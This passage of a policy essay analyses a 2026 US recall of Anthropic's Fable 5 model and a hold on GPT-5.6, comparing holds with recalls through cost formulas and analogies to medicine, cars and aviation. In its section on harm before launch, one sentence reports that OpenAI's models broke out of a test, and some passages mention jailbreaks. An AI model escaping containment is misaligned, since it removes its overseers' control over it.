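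The court rulings concern a different department's decision, so they do not establish why Commerce acted in June. The White House's denial does not explain why officials left GPT-5.5 alone even though Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury secretary he was worried about every company's frontier models. Internal records might settle this if they showed whether anyone checked other models before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter. Without those records, one can reasonably conclude that the government treated similar capabilities differently, but not that it did so to punish Anthropic or help a competitor.

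### Eighteen days and a three-month lead

American officials and companies often justify fast releases by pointing to Chinese competitors, so it is useful to compare the length of the stop with the size of the American lead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by finding the first day a public closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of capabilities.

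On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, about a fifth of that gap, and the hold on GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, about an eighth.

Other estimates of the gap are similar. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026, which would make 18 days about 15% of the gap. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb estimates 3.4 months, based on GLM-5.2, the model that came out during the shutdown.

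These comparisons are rough because stopping sales does not stop research. Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights and could continue developing its next model, although the order may have kept some foreign staff from working on it. The 18-day stop brought Chinese developers 18 days closer only if lost revenue, lost user data or absent staff delayed Anthropic's later models by the same amount.

The gap also changes for reasons unrelated to government. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind, only because no better open-weight model had been released. That 29-day increase was longer than the whole stop on Fable 5.

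Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lead is longer. The index measures general capability, so a country three months behind overall could be much further behind, or level, in finding software flaws, the ability that worried American officials.

The comparison still helps in judging claims about the race. One 18-day stop did not end the American lead. Stops of that length on every major release would be more serious, particularly if companies could not earn enough between stops to pay for the next model.

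### Foreign customers and allies

French politicians across the political spectrum reacted to the order by calling for more independence from American technology. Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, a French AI developer. Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity that someone else could switch off, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony". A European Commission spokesman said the order showed the need for technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers.

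Companies and governments in other countries tried to benefit from the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three releases within days of it. Z.AI promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that customers in any country could run themselves, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese developer Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from "the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, also told customers to consider open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

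Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three releases responses to the order. The marketing plausibly was, but Z.AI must have been building GLM-5.2 before the order, because training a large model takes much longer than a few days. The releases are good evidence that sellers saw an opportunity, but much weaker evidence that foreign customers changed what they bought.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, told Axios that uncertainty about future American shutdowns is "a big advantage to open models". A customer that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them whatever the American or Chinese government decides. But running the best models requires expensive hardware, and a customer that rents access to a Chinese model can also lose it. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it did not have enough computing capacity,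 according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

Past export controls offer some support for Chorzempa's view. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, writes that strict American rules on products such as night-vision equipment and commercial satellites encouraged foreign alternatives. An 18-day restriction gives foreign companies less reason to invest in a competitor than rules that last for years do. But they may invest anyway if they expect more restrictions, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose this one.

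Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the claim that the United States used a "kill switch" against Europe. He points out that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, and then used export controls, which distinguish between Americans and foreigners, because they were the only strong legal tool immediately available. He also says Europe would weaken its own cyber defences by giving up American models.

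His argument about the original order is convincing, but it fits less well with what happened on 26 June, when the government let selected American organisations resume using Mythos 5 while European partners had to wait. For at least four days, the restriction favoured American organisations. That does not mean officials intended to harm Europe, since they may have trusted the organisations they knew best.

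A European hospital or bank also has to plan for losing access to a model, whether or not the US government intends to harm it. Christakis accepts that this dependence on American models is real and says allies should at least have received notice. The analyst Evans (2026) wrote after the recall ended that access to the best American models seemed to depend on who had the most influence in the White House that week. A published procedure would reassure foreign customers more than a promise of good intentions would.

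The American government has its own reason to care about these effects, because it runs a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios that the sudden removal of the best models showed that officials no longer cared about the strategy behind the programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

### How companies have responded

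Companies now give the government more access before a launch. Anthropic promised this as part of the deal that ended the recall, and Google submitted Gemini 4 Argon for the voluntary review. The recall probably strengthened an existing trend, because Anthropic had already shown Fable 5 to officials and OpenAI had agreed to reviews a week before the order.

Linthicum predicted that the order would have a "chilling effect" and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI did delay GPT-5.6, but at the government's request, and it released the more capable GPT-6 Astra in September. Linthicum also expected Anthropic and the government to settle within 48 hours and fall out again six weeks later. They reached a settlement after 18 days, and the government has not announced a second recall.

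A company that fears a recall might make fewer claims about what its model can do at launch. OpenAI, however, announced that Astra was its first model to pass the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. Outsiders would struggle to detect such caution in other companies, because they cannot see the claims a company decided not to make.

Companies could also keep their best models for internal use, where the models can speed up research without the risk that a shutdown would anger customers. Anthropic's release pause in November may have this effect, since staff can use a finished model while the public waits. But Anthropic gave safety reasons for the pause and also promised to delay its own use of new frontier models in capabilities research. There is no public evidence that the June order led any company to use its models more internally.

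Publishing a model's weights would protect it from a recall. Amazon, whose warning helped to take Fable 5 offline, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. By Raschka's measure of general ability, Ergo matched the score that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. Amazon may have had ordinary commercial reasons for publishing the weights, such as selling the computing power to run Ergo. Anthropic and OpenAI still keep the weights of their best models private, which they must do to control who uses them.

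Customers can protect themselves more simply by keeping a second company's model ready. Axios expected the order to give businesses another reason to avoid long contracts with one developer. Ramp's figures suggest only a slow change by July, when 6.1% of businesses using AI paid for platforms that offer open-weight models, up 0.2 percentage points in a month. Some businesses may have arranged a backup from another large American developer instead. Such a backup would help if the government recalled one company's model again, but not if it restricted several at once, as it did at the end of June.

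## When a hold costs less than a recall

A hold makes everyone wait, even for a model that turns out to be harmless. Relying on a recall causes no disruption if nobody needs one, but if the model has a serious fault, some people suffer harm before access ends and customers lose a tool they were using. Which is better depends mostly on how likely a serious fault is and how quickly someone could stop the harm after launch.

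### Rules before harm and remedies after it

Economists distinguish *ex ante* rules, which apply before anyone is hurt, from *ex post* remedies, which apply afterwards. A hold is ex ante. The classic work on ex post remedies is about liability, where whoever caused the harm pays damages. A recall ends access to the model instead. Like liability, though, it comes after launch, and the fear of it can make a company more careful beforehand.

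In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four things that decide whether regulation before harm or liability after it works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For frontier AI, the first and last favour waiting, because developers usually know their models better than officials do and a review before launch has to cover harmless models too. The other two favour acting early, because a large enough cyberattack could do more damage than the developer could pay for, and a hospital might never learn which model helped the attacker. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984), concludes that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best.

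*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) reaches a similar conclusion from a different problem. A company often can't predict how much care a court will later demand. If it is very unsure, a little extra care barely changes its chance of losing in court, so it takes too little. If it is only slightly unsure, it may take too much, because a little extra care could save it from paying for all the harm. A minimum safety standard helps in the first case and makes things worse in the second. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the argument needs an additional, mild assumption.

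Kolstad and his co-authors find that when a government uses both regulation and liability, the minimum level of care it requires should normally be lower than the ideal, because the threat of liability leads companies to take the remaining care. If the same reasoning applies to recalls, a government that can recall a model does not need a hold long enough to find every fault.

### The comparison

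Suppose a hold costs c per day and lasts T days. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious fault, and q the share of such faults that testers would find and fix during the hold. After launch, a fault does harm h per day for d days, until someone finds it and access ends. The recall then causes disruption R.

Without a hold, the expected cost is p(hd + R). With one, it is cT + p(1 − q)(hd + R), since testers miss some faults. Subtracting one from the other, the hold is cheaper when:

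cT < pq(hd + R)

In an example with invented units, a hold on a hosted model costs 10 a day for 20 days, or 200 in total. The chance of a serious fault is 0.1, and testers would catch it 80% of the time during the hold. A fault found only after launch does 100 units of harm a day for three days and leads to a recall that costs 500. On average, the hold saves 0.1 × 0.8 × (300 + 500) = 64, so it costs about three times what it saves.

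Now suppose the developer plans to publish the weights. Nobody can retrieve the copies, so there is no recall cost, but the harm continues. If it lasts 365 days, the same hold saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 36,500 = 2,920, almost 15 times its cost.

The next table shows how far each assumption about the hosted model would have to change, with the others fixed, for the hold to break even.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Break-even value |
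|---|---|---|
| Cost of the hold per day (c) | 10 | 3.2 |
| Length of the hold (T) | 20 days | 6.4 days |
| Chance of a serious fault (p) | 10% | 31% |
| Share of faults caught (q) | 80% | None, since catching all of them saves only 80 |
| Harm per day (h) | 100 | 667 |
| Days until access ends (d) | 3 | 20 |
| Disruption from a recall (R) | 500 | 2,200 |

The number of days until access ends is probably the easiest of these to get wrong. The government ordered Fable 5's recall three days after its public release, but it acted that soon only because Amazon's researchers had looked for a weakness and reported it. Attackers who found a fault first and kept quiet could easily use it for more than 20 days.

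The length of the hold also affects how many faults testers catch. Suppose they find 60% of serious faults in the first four days and another 20% in the next 16. For the hosted model, the first four days cost 40 and save 48, while the next 16 cost 160 and save 16, so a four-day hold is worthwhile but a 20-day hold is not. For the open-weight model, the last 16 days save 730, so the longer hold is worthwhile.

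The harm per day should include only harm that attackers could not have done without the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* bases its whole analysis on this point, because withholding a model delays only people who have no adequate substitute. If attackers could get an equally useful model elsewhere after 25 days, the hold on the open-weight model would only break even.

The formula also leaves out mistaken recalls, which matter a great deal in judging the June order. If there were a 30% chance that officials would recall the hosted model over a minor fault, and a hold would have settled their doubts, the hold would save another 150 units, bringing its total saving to 214, slightly more than its cost. A government that is quick to recall models therefore has a stronger reason to examine them before launch.

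Real figures are too uncertain to show whether a hold costs less than a recall. Lost sales are roughly estimated at $340 million for the GPT-5.6 hold and $400 million for the Fable 5 recall, and both estimates are probably too high. If both figures applied to one model, and p and q were the same as in the example, the hold would be worth its cost only if a serious fault did at least $3.85 billion of harm before the recall.

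### What a launch teaches

Besides the harm considered so far, a launch also produces information. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator that can learn an activity's effects only by allowing it. They find that the regulator should block the activity in advance only if both conditions hold: it expects the activity to do more harm than good, and undoing the activity later would cost more than a certain threshold.

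Suppose an activity is equally likely to gain society 10 units or lose it 12 in the first period, and that the later period counts five times as much. The first period loses 1 unit on average. But if the regulator can stop a harmful activity at no cost after the first period, society has a 50% chance of gaining 50 units later and avoids the later loss. Allowing the activity is then worth 24 units on average, and it remains worthwhile until the cost of stopping it reaches 48.

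Companies can raise that cost deliberately. American regulators cleared Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 and sued over it six years later. By then Facebook had begun integrating the two services, which would make a break-up more expensive. An AI developer could in the same way build a new model into as many products as possible soon after launch, so that officials would hesitate to recall it. Officials who expect this have a reason to act before launch.

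Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, applies similar reasoning to AI. In his model, society gains b from using AI in each of two periods but suffers damage d if the AI is harmful, and full use in the first period reveals whether it is. With b = 1, d = 3 and a weight of 0.9 on the second period, full release is worthwhile up to about a 49% chance of harmful AI if society can reverse the decision. If it cannot, immediate full release is best only up to about 21%. Hosted and open-weight models differ in the same way.

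*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) instead recommends gradual adoption. Gans traces the disagreement to Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society learns about the risks over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Their assumption fits jailbreaks, which testers can look for during a hold, while Gans's fits faults that appear only in public use.

A limited preview is a compromise between a hold and a full release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) propose that a regulator either approve a model immediately or require a trial on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide between full release and withdrawal. They note that financial regulators already run such trials for new products, and that several countries have tested driverless cars in restricted areas.

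### What the formula leaves out

The biggest omission is the benefit to defenders. A hold that shuts everyone out also delays the people who would use the model to repair software, so each day of the hold does more harm. A preview for defenders reduces that harm and may also reduce the harm after launch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race. Attackers have to find a flaw and write an exploit, while defenders have to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. Defenders gain little when both sides get the same better AI model, because attackers speed up too, but they do benefit from a head start. For Claude Mythos Preview, the best head start in the paper's race model was about 168 days.

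The results from Landolt and colleagues support giving defenders a head start, but they are a poor guide to how long it should be. The best head start fell to 84 days when the race involved one flaw instead of two. The researchers also chose the daily cost of delay themselves, from a range where it would make a difference, and took each AI model's capabilities from five imaginary experts played by GPT-5.1.

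A head start also helps only if defenders act before attackers find a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives an example in which defenders take two years on average to put protection in place and attackers take three months to find another model. A one-year preview then has an 11% chance of working, and extending it barely raises that chance.

A small chance of catastrophe can change the result. Suppose one serious fault in 100 led to a disaster costing a million units on the first day, too early for any recall. The hold on the hosted model would then save 864 units instead of 64. If the odds were one in 1,000, it would save 144, which is less than its cost. Nobody has good evidence for choosing between those odds, so people who disagree about catastrophic risk will disagree about holds even if they accept every other number.

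The economics of regulation gives some support for caution. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, find that regulators should be able to ban a product without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large. But they study products that companies cannot easily modify, such as asbestos, whereas Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in the working-paper version of their article, suggest that when a harm is so new that its effects are unclear but possibly catastrophic, governments may have to rely only on rules that apply before harm occurs, because a lawsuit might have no chance of success.

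Officials can also misuse the power to stop a model. They might hold back a critic's model and clear a supporter's, or recall one to punish its developer. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* allows for "political capture" as a drawback of keeping a model under control, but does not try to measure it. The danger may be greater with holds, because officials would have influence over every launch and the public might never hear of a hold.

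The formula also leaves out harm that occurs before launch. A thief could steal the weights during a hold, or the model could break out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July. More testing might create more chances for a breakout. Preventing theft and breakouts requires better laboratory security, which a later release date does not provide.

### Medicines, cars and aircraft

American regulators already make this choice for other dangerous products, and they make it differently in each industry.

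| | Medicines | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who allows the first sale? | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), after clinical trials | The manufacturer, which certifies that the car meets federal standards | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates many checks to manufacturers |
| Who can act later? | The FDA can withdraw its approval, though companies start most recalls | The manufacturer, or the federal road safety regulator if it refuses | The FAA can ground every aircraft of one type |
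| Is the harm reversible? | Some side effects stop with the drug, but others are permanent | A repair fixes the car but not the injuries | Rarely, since a crash can kill everyone on board |
| How do faults come to light? | Companies must report serious side effects, and doctors and patients can | Manufacturers must report safety defects, and drivers can complain | Airlines and manufacturers report failures, and independent investigators study crashes |

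In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) attribute part of this pattern to how much a good product benefits people other than its maker. Where that benefit is large, as with medicines, they argue for relying more on approval and less on liability, because fear of lawsuits could stop companies from developing the product. They also argue that approval should be fairly lenient in these cases.

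The best-known case for a hold comes from medicine. Figueroa and colleagues cite the American ban on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, so it never went on general sale in the United States. In countries that had allowed it, thousands of babies were born with damaged limbs, and withdrawing the drug could not undo the harm to them.

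The comparison with AI fails because the timescales differ. Henry and colleagues put the average time from a drug's first laboratory tests to FDA approval at 12 years, while a frontier model can lose its lead within months. A drug trial also tests a fixed chemical for a particular use, and the disease doesn't change in response to the published results, whereas attackers read a model's test results and change their tactics. A drug mostly harms the patient who takes it, who can weigh the risk with a doctor, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model.

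It makes sense to let car makers decide when a car is ready to sell. Kolstad and his co-authors say governments tend to control new hazards in advance, whereas courts have long experience of deciding who should pay for familiar ones such as car accidents. Car makers can also certify their cars against public safety standards. AI developers have no equivalent for dangerous cyber capabilities, because the American threshold is secret.

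A defective brake usually causes accidents one at a time, so the manufacturer has a chance to notice the pattern, whereas a jailbreak can spread to thousands of attackers in a day. But a hosted model is much easier to recall than a car.

Both systems rely on companies to report faults, but it is hard to give companies a reason to look for them. In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, a company has no reason to look for harm if finding it leads only to a fine. A developer that expects a recall whenever it reports a jailbreak has a similar reason not to look.

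Aircraft are perhaps the closest comparison. A few companies make very complex products, and the regulator depends on their expertise and can ground a whole fleet at once. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. According to Henry and colleagues, the FAA authorised it after less than two years of tests. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, and US airlines could not carry passengers on it again until late 2020.

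In the formula's terms, the FAA had the power to end the harm quickly but did not use it until more than four months after the first crash. A longer hold could have saved those lives if testers had found the fault in the flight-control software, but otherwise it would only have delayed the first crash.

A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders. But someone who uses an AI model to break into a bank may leave no sign that a model was involved, and the developer holds the records that would show it. Regulators who copied the aviation system would also need investigators with the right to see those records. Otherwise the regulators could not estimate how long a fault had been doing harm, or tell whether a hold would have done less harm overall than a recall.
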